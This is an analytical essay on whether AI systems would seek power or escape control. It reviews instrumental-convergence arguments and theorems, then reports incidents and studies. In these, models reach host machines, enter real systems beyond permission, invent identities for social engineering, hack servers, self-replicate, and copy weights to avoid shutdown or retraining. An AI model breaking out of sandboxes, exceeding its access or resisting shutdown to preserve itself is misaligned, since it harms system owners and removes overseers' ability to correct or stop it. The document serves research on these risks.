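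In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used a shared internal system as a message board without permission, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

### A strong search for good answers

The 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that an AI can set off such a chain without desires or self-knowledge. Its example is a very capable language model that only answers questions. The model has no goals of its own, keeps no memory between answers, and doesn't know what machine it runs on.

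A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run all of that code. The user decides not to run the program.

The proposed program is an agent, since it has a goal and takes actions towards it. The model wrote it because training had made the model good at finding effective answers, which agents often are, and not because it wanted to become an agent. The prompt was the model's only source for the fact that it was a language model, and its method for having a program call it was a guess. The essay suggests that if the user forbids the model to call itself, it will recommend using another model.

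The essay then describes what could happen if the user ran the program. Copies of the model improve the program, spread across a local cluster of computers and organise themselves into a system that relentlessly pursues paperclips. This part is much more speculative, and the essay includes the caveat that code is fragile and the program might crash.

One commenter says the essay reads more like a story than an argument. The commenter also thinks it separates skill at finding good plans too sharply from agency, because an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. The author replies that the model in the story also works step by step, and that being able to think of a good next action is still different from taking it.

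Another commenter objects that most highly optimised results are harmless. An extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, for instance, is only a number on paper. The author replies that the measurement is safe because the range of possible answers is so narrow. By that reasoning, the blog post is right about an ordinary chess program, but its argument is little reassurance about a system that can output any program.

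In the story, the user's only safeguard is to read the program and decline to run it. A commenter predicted that someone would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button. With today's agents, the harness often runs the model's code automatically.

### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a blog post that describes itself as preliminary brainstorming, proposes preventing all this by keeping the system ignorant of itself. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. This one would learn to predict data about the world, but its model of the world would contain no concept of itself. It might know from the news that an AI project was using a certain supercomputer in Mexico without concluding that it was that project.

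In the post's example, researchers would have the oracle find the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. The scenario might describe a scientist who combines two particular therapies, and the researchers would then try the combination themselves. The post argues that a system that does not know it runs on a computer could not try to preserve or copy itself. To keep it from knowing, designers would separate information about the world from information about the system, and perhaps prove mathematically that the two never mix.

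Readers of the post doubted that the oracle would stay unaware. One pointed out that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training for better predictions could favour a system that models itself. This reader saw no way to tell in advance whether it would. The author still thought a strict separation might prevent this, but accepted that one of the three original examples was wrong.

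The oracle's success would also put it in the news. If it found a cure for cancer and kept reading the internet, it would learn about a famous oracle in Mexico and might read its own source code. If it were then asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that the scientists in Mexico would find one by asking their oracle. The post suggests asking instead for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle.

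The computer itself could also leak information into the oracle's model. One example in the post is a race condition, a flaw that makes a program's result depend on which of two operations finishes first. The timing depends on the physical machine, so the result would carry some information about that machine.

An AI may not need self-knowledge to cause harm. In the comments, the post's author distinguished behaviour that a system stumbles on and repeats from behaviour it chooses through foresight. The author argued that only foresight about the real world is unusually dangerous, and asked for a counterexample. One commenter described a program whose only purpose is to fill memory with zeros. By chance, it finds a flaw that lets it write outside its own memory. It then stumbles on the network and floods other computers with requests because their replies contain zeros. The commenter admitted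 that this would take a lot of luck, but warned against underestimating how lucky a powerful optimiser can be.

The tic-tac-toe network also happened to find a way to crash other programs, but that took a single move. The commenter's program would need to make a series of lucky discoveries in several different systems.

Even if the proposal worked, it wouldn't protect people from ordinary agents. Its author considered it incompatible with reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train their leading models. A commenter added that if an oracle needs a powerful model of the whole world, someone will soon use that model to build an agent, because agents are so useful.

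The same commenter argued that a system becomes an agent when it chooses its outputs for their predicted consequences, whether or not its memory contains the sentence "I am running on this computer". This weakens Arbital's requirement that a system understand that it is a program before it will value computing power. Suppose a system chooses actions to find a cure, and has learned that a certain drug-search program works faster on more machines. It could start copies of that program on other computers without recognising the program as itself.

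## Do most goals lead to seeking resources?

In the drug-search example, the goal of curing cancer could make it worthwhile to take over other people's computers. But instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three versions of it. Applied to this example, the weakest version is that the system would benefit from more computers. A stronger version is that it would take them. The strongest is that it would take them at the cost of human control, by which Thorstad means that humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

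### Gaining from computers and taking them

In stating the thesis in 2012, Bostrom wrote that some things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow denies that this follows. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve all sorts of ends, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time that Gallow values more and might fail anyway. Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even with no risk of arrest, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

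Both points apply to the drug-search example. The extra machines would be equally useful to the system in every version, but taking them could be the worse plan if the system might be detected, if its goal included a penalty for taking them, or if it could ask for them instead.

Taking computers is also much less than taking control from humanity. Once the system in the example has enough machines to test every compound, another would not help. If it broke out to get those machines, the researchers would lose control of one system and some owners would lose the use of their computers. The strongest claim, that a system would take control from humanity, needs further assumptions. For example, the system might have a goal that more resources would always help it achieve, or it might be able and willing to permanently stop people it expects to interfere.

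### A theorem about most goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the claim about most goals mathematically, using a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite number of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. If γ is very close to 1, almost all that matters is where the agent ends up.

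Researchers usually choose a reward function and look for the optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward. Turner and colleagues instead kept the environment fixed and asked what the optimal policies for different reward functions have in common.

They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a state s, an agent's power is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

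V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

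### Three goals in four

Now suppose the system decides once and for all whether to leave its sandbox. Staying leads to one final outcome, A. Leaving lets it choose among three others, B, C and D. The four outcomes get independent random values from the same distribution, and no two are equal. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four require leaving, so the chance that leaving is best is three in four.

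Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on any particular distribution, so they define "most" by taking a reward function and considering every way of reassigning its numbers to different states. If the four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order, there are 24 possible orders. The 10 falls on A in six of them and on B, C or D in the other 18, so leaving is better in 18 orders and worse in six. Orders in which both choices are equally good, which can occur when some numbers are the same, aren't counted for either side. Leaving is best for "most" reward functions if, whichever numbers we start with, it is better in at least as many orders as it is worse.

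The theorem applies only if the options after leaving include a copy of the options after staying, with different states in the same roles. In the small case, B can take the place of A. Swapping the values of A and B then turns any reward function that favours staying into one that favours leaving, so at least as many reward functions favour leaving as staying. The theorem guarantees no more than that, and the three-to-one margin comes from this particular example.

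The main application is to shutdown. In many models, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that keeps running can reach several other final states. Under most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run therefore does best by avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player with a ghost just to the left can move into it and end the game, or turn away and keep thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions favour turning away, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

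### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover the part of the scenario where the system acquires computers. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

They do prove that going to the position with more power is not always best. In one small environment, the agent can go straight to a position that gives it a choice of two final outcomes, or to another position from which it can reach those two and one more. The second position gives it more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but going there is best only for the one in three goals that rank the additional outcome highest, and is a detour for the rest. Breaking out of a sandbox would also be a detour if the system could find the same cure sooner from inside.

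Random goals also treat danger very differently from the goal of finding a cure. Suppose that the researchers catch the system with probability d when it leaves and shut it down, and that shutdown is a fifth outcome with its own random value. If all values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of B, C and D is worth 3/4 on average and shutdown is worth 1/2. The probability that leaving beats staying is then

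(1 − d) × 3/4 + d × 1/2 = 0.75 − 0.25d.

Even if leaving always ends in capture and shutdown, it is the best choice for half of all random goals, because a random goal is as likely to rank shutdown above staying as below it. A system that values only finding a cure gets nothing from shutdown, so certain capture would deter it. The proportion of random goals that favour leaving is therefore little guide to what this system would risk.

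The theorem gives some support to the claim that a system would gain from breaking out of its sandbox, provided that breaking out gives it more possible outcomes. To conclude that the system would take computers, we would also have to assume that it plans perfectly, that it loses little by breaking out, and that its goal is not one of the exceptions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers try to specify good reward functions.

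The result on shutdown bears most directly on human control. Turner and colleagues infer from it that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. But they say they don't yet formally understand when such agents would disempower others, and they warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also draws an agent's goals at random, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In this model, desires assign a value to each possible history of the world, including the agent's own choices, so an agent can dislike breaking out in itself, whatever it leads to. Gallow assumes that every history has the same expected value, that its actual value is equally likely to be above or below that by any given amount, and that the values of different histories are independent.

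Under these assumptions, an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. For some desires, acquiring extra resources is clearly a waste of time. If an agent wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire advanced technology would delay the delivery.

Gallow finds that an agent whose desires are chosen at random has no general bias towards survival, better technology, better reasoning or more resources. It is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that allow more choices later and, in many simple decisions, keeping its present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

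A bias here means only that an agent choosing among n options has a greater than 1/n chance of picking a particular one. Gallow points out that someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still unlikely to say either. In a one-off decision among three acts, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen, however we describe the acts.

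Gallow illustrates the bias towards later choices with a game in which an agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. With four prizes, three of the four possible plans begin by waiting. If all four plans are equally likely to be best, the agent waits on the first day with probability 3/4. The sandbox example has the same structure, so Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues about it.

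Researchers disagree about what a bias towards options that leave more choices for later implies. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of the possible plans start with at least one round of roulette, so the bias favours playing, despite a one-in-six risk of death. An agent can therefore prefer to keep choosing without being especially inclined to survive.

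In the sandbox scenario, the bias against chance works in the other direction. A plan with many possible results has a value near the average, because good and bad results partly cancel out, so it is less likely to be either the best plan or the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, three acts differ only in how much they leave to chance. The agent chooses the one that leaves the least to chance with a probability of about 38 percent, and the other two with probabilities of about 33 and 29 percent. Breaking out of a sandbox would give a system more choices if it succeeded, but would leave a lot to chance. Gallow doesn't know which bias would be stronger.

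This leaves largely intact the claim that the system would gain from more computers, since Gallow accepts that such claims are plausible for some items on Bostrom's list. But we can't infer from random desires alone that the system would take them, and we can infer even less about human control. Gallow argues that a world without people might involve fewer choices for the agent, because other agents force it to make decisions.

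### Complete plans and first steps

A reader of a 2023 draft of Gallow's paper objected that comparing complete plans misses the point of instrumental convergence. Even if any two plans are equally likely to be preferred, nearly all the best plans could begin with the same step.

The sandbox example shows how both can be true. The AI has four complete plans: it can stay and get A, or leave and get B, C or D. Compared with any single escape plan, staying is equally likely to be better or worse. But three of the four plans begin with leaving, so leaving is the best first step three times out of four.

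The reader proposed a larger example, in which an agent has a million steps to edit the 1,000 numbers that describe its world. Gallow replied that it was hard to say what randomly chosen desires would favour, because plans that acquired more power would be more numerous but also less predictable. The reader then removed both differences by supposing that nothing happens by chance and that the agent always has the same number of actions. The agent can change any number by 0.01 at a time, or first improve its technology and then change numbers by 0.1 at a time. The reader thought that nearly all the best plans could start with the improvement.

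The answer depends on how we pick goals at random. If every history has an independent value, as Gallow assumes, and each first step leads to equally many histories, the improvement has no advantage, because it gives the agent different histories to choose from but not more of them. The reader's random goals can instead give similar worlds similar values, so an agent often benefits from being able to move further from where it started. Other commenters also thought it unrealistic to treat the values of similar worlds as independent.

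A system searching for drugs has the kind of goal the reader described, because it values two histories with the same cure about equally, even if they differ in other ways. A general means of reaching cures is therefore more valuable to it than it is in Gallow's model. One commenter went further and rejected counting possible goals at all, arguing that the only probabilities that aren't arbitrary come from how developers actually train AI systems. Gallow responded to such doubts by asking which distribution supporters of instrumental convergence would prefer.

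### Thorstad's objections to the strongest claim

Thorstad considers an informal argument for the strongest claim. According to this argument, people will soon deploy many AI systems with goals that differ from what people want, and these systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that some mismatch is likely. But a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals without being a threat. To be a threat, a system would have to care far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed this concern.

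Thorstad quotes an example of such a goal from Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours to test its compounds. Thorstad replies that this assumes a primitive understanding of instructions. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would use this method, it refused and said the goal was to save lives and reduce suffering.

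This is a fair objection to the idea that a capable system would misunderstand the instruction. It is weaker evidence about what such a system would do because, as Soares argued, a system can understand an intention without having it as a goal. In the drug-search example, whether the system leaves its bounds depends on the size of the penalty c it puts on doing so. The model's reply shows that it can describe a large penalty, but not that an agent would apply one when choosing its actions.

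Thorstad's objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem are stronger. The theorem is mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the conclusion in dispute is that an agent would disempower humanity. In the technical sense, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. We can't tell whether this power comes at anyone's expense without knowing the goal.

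Another objection is about how we count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can move around freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

We can do the same to the sandbox example. Suppose that a system that stays can choose among nine outcomes, which differ only in the picture on its screen. If we give all twelve outcomes independent random values, staying is best in nine cases out of twelve. This reverses the three-in-four result, although nothing important about the sandbox has changed.

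Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to fix. If they would treat its states as nearly the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The second answer seems right, so someone has to judge which outcomes differ in ways a goal is likely to reflect. A thousand hijacked computers might pass that test better than nine pictures, because they would let a system do things it otherwise could not. That argument depends on what computers make possible rather than on the number of states.

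Thorstad also doubts that reassigning an agent's values tells us much about the agent. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would behave terribly with the numbers swapped, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options creates many more reassignments that favour crime, but doesn't make the person more likely to become a criminal. Similarly, researchers who train a system to look for drugs don't choose its values at random.

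These objections weaken the strongest claims more than the weaker ones. Thorstad accepts that people with many different goals sometimes pursue money, and AI systems with many different goals could likewise sometimes pursue computers. A system might break out, use a few hundred machines, find its cure and never threaten humanity as a whole. Even if Thorstad is right that nobody has established the catastrophic claim, the breakout scenario could still be plausible.

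### Tarsney's partial defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney thinks the idea of convergence contains an important truth and tries to state it without assuming much about an agent's goals or environment.

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Its position determines which probabilities it can give to each outcome. The agent's goals are random in the sense that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most, no pattern of values is ruled out, and it almost certainly isn't indifferent among all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not require the values of different outcomes to be independent.

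An advantage is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as to turn it down, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than not, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney asks which of these definitions power meets, where having more power means being able to bring about a wider range of probabilities.

Suppose the possible outcomes are a cure for cancer, a cure for Alzheimer's disease and no cure. In the sandbox, the system can work towards either cure with up to a 10 percent chance of success, or do nothing and be certain of no cure. More computers raise the maximum chance to 40 percent, and the system can still do nothing. It keeps every option it had and gains new ones. Tarsney proves that this kind of advantage is strictly convergent.

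If no two outcomes have the same value, a random agent has a 2/3 probability of liking one of the cures best, in which case it always chooses more computers. It has a 1/3 probability of liking "no cure" best, in which case it gains nothing from more computers and chooses at random. Overall, it chooses more computers with a probability of 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

If the extra power helps with every possible aim, every agent that isn't completely indifferent will choose it. Suppose other researchers might find a cure anyway, and more computers would also help the system prevent this. Then even an agent that wanted no cure would gain from having them. Tarsney gives computing power, money and energy as examples of resources that might work this way, but admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

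Tarsney's theorem shows that an agent that gains from an advantage will also accept some risk to get it. The theorem doesn't give a figure for that risk, which depends on the agent's goal and situation. Here, by the same calculation as in the drug search, an agent that values only the cancer cure breaks out if d is below 0.75.

### Choices that power cannot rank

Real choices rarely have the neat structure of this example, because most actions open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can correctly predict an agent's choice in every such case without more information about its goals.

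The proof compares two kinds of control over a random event with four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers to rule that one out, because this guarantees a good result, while the other kind of control would give it only a 5/6 chance of one. But an agent that wants just one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, because 1/2 is better than 1/3.

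The system in the scenario is of the hard-to-please kind because its goal is a single outcome, a cure. It would value power that made this outcome more likely. A system whose main goal was to avoid harming patients might prefer a safer position with fewer computers. We need to know the systems' goals to predict which would break out, but the convergence thesis was supposed to let us predict this without knowing them.

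The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could offer an agent a better result, whatever its goal. Power that is nearly absolute is almost as attractive, so most agents would want it unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it. Tarsney thinks the thesis will predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful have many rivals and seeking power is risky.

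A system with 500 hijacked machines is far from having absolute power, so Tarsney's strongest result applies less to the break-out itself than to a version of the scenario in which the system expects to keep growing until nobody can stop it.

Even then, one agent's power doesn't have to reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, where everyone would give way if anyone asked for different toppings, so each person could have any pizza they wanted. But once people want different things and stop giving way, one person can be sure of their choice only if the others can't block it. Similarly, the system could gain power without reducing the researchers' power if they would gladly give it more computers. But if they want to be able to switch it off and it would try to keep running, copies they can't reach reduce their control.

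Tarsney also allows that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself. With random goals, such an aversion is as likely as an attraction, so it may not remove the general tendency. Researchers training a system will try to make the aversion more likely, and Tarsney is unsure how hard that will be. The paper does not argue that real AI systems will have goals that are close to random.

### Replies that assume more

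One way to answer Gallow is to drop the assumption that we know nothing about the agent's situation, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do in replies to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI. They accept that some traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals. But they suggest that AI systems may operate in hostile conditions, with people constantly destroying and replacing them and frustrating most of their goals. A desire for survival or power would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

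This adds a reason to resist human control, but it relies on further assumptions that need their own evidence. Cappelen and colleagues divide the question into how likely an AI is to seek power, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely catastrophe would be if both happened. They do not claim that the combined probability is high; their argument only requires it to lower the chance of successfully aligning AI with human values by a few percentage points.

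Aaron Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a more direct argument about control. If people can cancel a project before it is finished, the agent's expected success is lower. In the drug search, a 10 percent chance that the researchers cancel the project before any testing reduces the chance of a cure by a tenth. The same would be true of any goal that takes time to achieve, so Gallow's worries about the distribution we draw goals from do not affect the direction of the incentive.

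Under Clark's conditions, the agent must regard its goal as settled and see no chance that people would cancel the project for a good reason, such as a mistake in the agent's work. The goal also must not depend on the welfare of the people who can intervene. An agent uncertain about its goal may prefer to keep human oversight, because a decision to stop it could give it useful information.

Clark concedes to Gallow that even when these conditions hold, they provide "an incentive, not a prediction". The agent could reduce the risk of cancellation by removing the people in charge, but also by influencing them, making itself indispensable or simply doing as they ask. Its choice depends on how much each option would set back its goal. In the scenario, copying itself beyond the researchers' reach might protect the search from cancellation. But if the attempt is likely to get the system shut down,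 it has a better chance of finding a cure by obeying them.

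## Which steps have AI systems carried out?

An incentive to break out of a sandbox matters only if an AI system can do it and would do it without being told to. Researchers have tested what systems can do much more than what they do unasked, usually by telling a model to break into a computer or copy itself. Most of the evidence about unasked behavior comes from accidents during testing and training.

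### Finding a flaw

On 26 March 2026, the FreeBSD Project, which develops a free operating system, announced a buffer overflow that a researcher had found using Claude. The flaw was in the kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and enforces every other program's permissions. According to *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026), part of the kernel copied data from incoming network messages into a buffer without checking that it would fit. A user of the machine's file-sharing service could exploit this to run code in the kernel and take control of the whole machine. Every supported version of FreeBSD had the flaw, but only machines that had loaded the affected component were vulnerable. The project released fixes the same day.

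The project credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The credit doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Carlini chose to use Claude for the job, so the case is evidence of its ability but not of what it does unprompted. An attacker would exploit this flaw over the network to get into a computer, so it would be more useful for copying an AI system to new machines than for getting one out of a sandbox.

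*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models could break into a server. The researchers, from the US group Palisade Research, planted a single vulnerability in a web application running on the server. They told the models which server to break into but not what the flaw was. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 gained root access in 35 of 36 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained it in 30 of 47.

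These were easy targets. The server had no intrusion detection or other layers of defence, and the application stored the login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely expose in this way.

### Reaching the host

In a 2024 test, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model reached the machine that hosted its test environment, although nobody had told it to. OpenAI had given it a "capture the flag" challenge, an exercise in which the player breaks into a computer to find hidden text called the flag. A bug in OpenAI's test system had kept the target computer, a container, from starting.

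OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that the model could not connect to the target, so it scanned the network to find out why. It found a control interface for the host that a configuration mistake had left open. It used the interface to list the containers on the host and briefly tried to repair the broken one. It then started a new copy of that container, altered to print the flag.

OpenAI called this benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, but also wrote that the example reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". When its goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources (access to the host) and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

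The case falls short of the third step of the scenario. The interface was already open, so the model did not need to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI had told it to break into a computer, though a different one. The host was a virtual machine, and OpenAI did not rely on it to keep the model contained. The model gained access to the host but used it only to finish the exercise.

It also happened only once, in a version of the model without the safety training OpenAI gives to models it releases. o1-preview was poor at hacking by today's standards. With twelve attempts at each hacking challenge, the final version solved 43 percent of the challenges meant for high-school students and 7.3 percent of those meant for professionals.

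More recent systems have got further. By July 2026 an OpenAI agent had obtained root access on the machine hosting its sandbox. Air and colleagues also mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped a sandbox, though they do not say whether anyone had told it to.

### Entering other people's systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them. Four of those runs affected the same organisation.

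In each test, Claude had to find a flag in a fictional setting, such as the internal network of an invented company. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it was given no limits on where it could look. The test environments were actually online, because Anthropic and the outside partner that provided them had misunderstood each other. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that in one test, the invented company that Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking had the same name as a real one. Claude got into the real systems by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords.

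Claude had been told that it was offline, so it had good reason to treat everything it could reach as part of the exercise. This makes the incidents weak evidence of whether it would leave a test on purpose. They are better evidence of ability, because the systems were real and no researcher had planted a flaw in them. Many of the 141,006 runs may have had no internet connection, so the six runs, about one in 23,500, don't show how often Claude would leave a test if it could.

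Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it applies to its public models so it could measure what the models could do without them. The company says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, again with the safeguards off. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, adds that the agents invented human identities and used them for social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access).

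The model in the institute's test had an open connection, so it did not need to break out of anything. The incident is evidence that a model with such a connection may exceed its permissions, which is a different failure from escaping a sandbox. OpenAI's agents did both that summer. They left their sandboxes and, as Greenblatt and two colleagues reported, hacked Hugging Face over several days.

### Copying a model when told to

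Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai first studied self-copying without any break-in, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They gave each of two open-weight models a program that let it run commands, then told each system to replicate itself on the device it was running on. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of both the model and its controlling program was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five of ten, and neither ever refused.

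Some failures show how much a system must know about itself to replicate. In three trials, Llama did not work out how to do it. For example, it did not recognise that a live copy needs a running model, or it treated a dummy server it had started as the model. In another failed trial, the system suspected a conflict between programs and ended the attempt by shutting down the server that was running its own model.

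A larger study the next year, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models and gave each the login details for a second container on the same physical server. The system had to transfer its own weights and program there, install missing software and start the copy. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded in seven. A model with about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which is small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three.

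The researchers also made the second container harder to use. One version had too little free disk space, and another had programs already using the network ports that the copy needed. Qwen2.5-72B deleted files to make room and stopped those programs. It had an instruction to replicate but none to delete anything, so these were instrumental steps towards a goal that people had given it.

*RepliBench*, which tested five leading models on a set of 86 tasks in 2025, reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the steps involved. The tasks also covered obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights and keeping a copy running for a long time. The two results are compatible because the Fudan systems started with access to their own weights and to the target machine.

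Air and colleagues put the break-in and the copying together. They gave each model a single instruction to break into the server and install a working AI system on it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Their main results, with success rates that leave out refusals, were:

| Model | Weights it copied | Refusals | Other runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 1 | 25 | 0 |
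| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0 | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 4 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 42 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 46 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

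Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) described the study as showing AI chatbots copying themselves, which is accurate for the Qwen models. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81 percent success rate shows that Claude Opus 4.6 could set up a working copy of Qwen, rather than of itself, on a computer it had broken into.

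Counting refusals as failures greatly lowers the success rate of some models. GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33 percent of runs to 15 percent. But refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could get past them by describing the task differently.

Breaking in was often easier than getting the copy to work. Claude Opus 4.5 gained root access in all 37 runs in which it cooperated and transferred the weights in 32, but only six of the copies answered requests. Opus 4.6, released three months later, produced 29 working copies in 36 runs.

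The copies could also copy themselves. Air and colleagues had a copy of Qwen3.5-122B attack a second server with a different flaw, and then repeated this with a third. The success rate was 9 percent on the second server and 6 percent on the third. If success at each stage is independent, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three. An attacker could improve those odds by retrying after each failure.

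In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain. It started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different planted flaw. The researchers gave one instruction at the beginning and did not intervene after that. The model made the three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

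AI-driven worms, such as the University of Toronto's prototype virus, likewise spread because people design them to.

Anthropic and OpenAI once listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that required stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, neither company's current rules require stronger safeguards when a model has this capability.

### Copying itself unasked

One of the Fudan experiments came closer to the scenario. Pan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a file about an upgrade and told it to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation". According to the file, the old version would be shut down permanently because it might replicate. In the trial they describe, the system copied itself to another server.

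The paper presents this as a case of a system copying itself without explicit instructions. Nobody had told it to replicate, but the researchers had told it to keep running, which in effect gave it survival as a goal. It only had to find a way to survive, whereas a system looking for a cancer cure would first have to work out that surviving would help it find one.

Air and colleagues cite other experiments in which models tried to copy themselves. Zhang et al. (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested did so when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. Meinke et al. (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that developers would replace them. Greenblatt et al. (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model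 then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

These results show that models can turn to copying themselves as a means to another goal. But the researchers designed each situation to give the model a reason to copy itself, and often an easy way to do it. The UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

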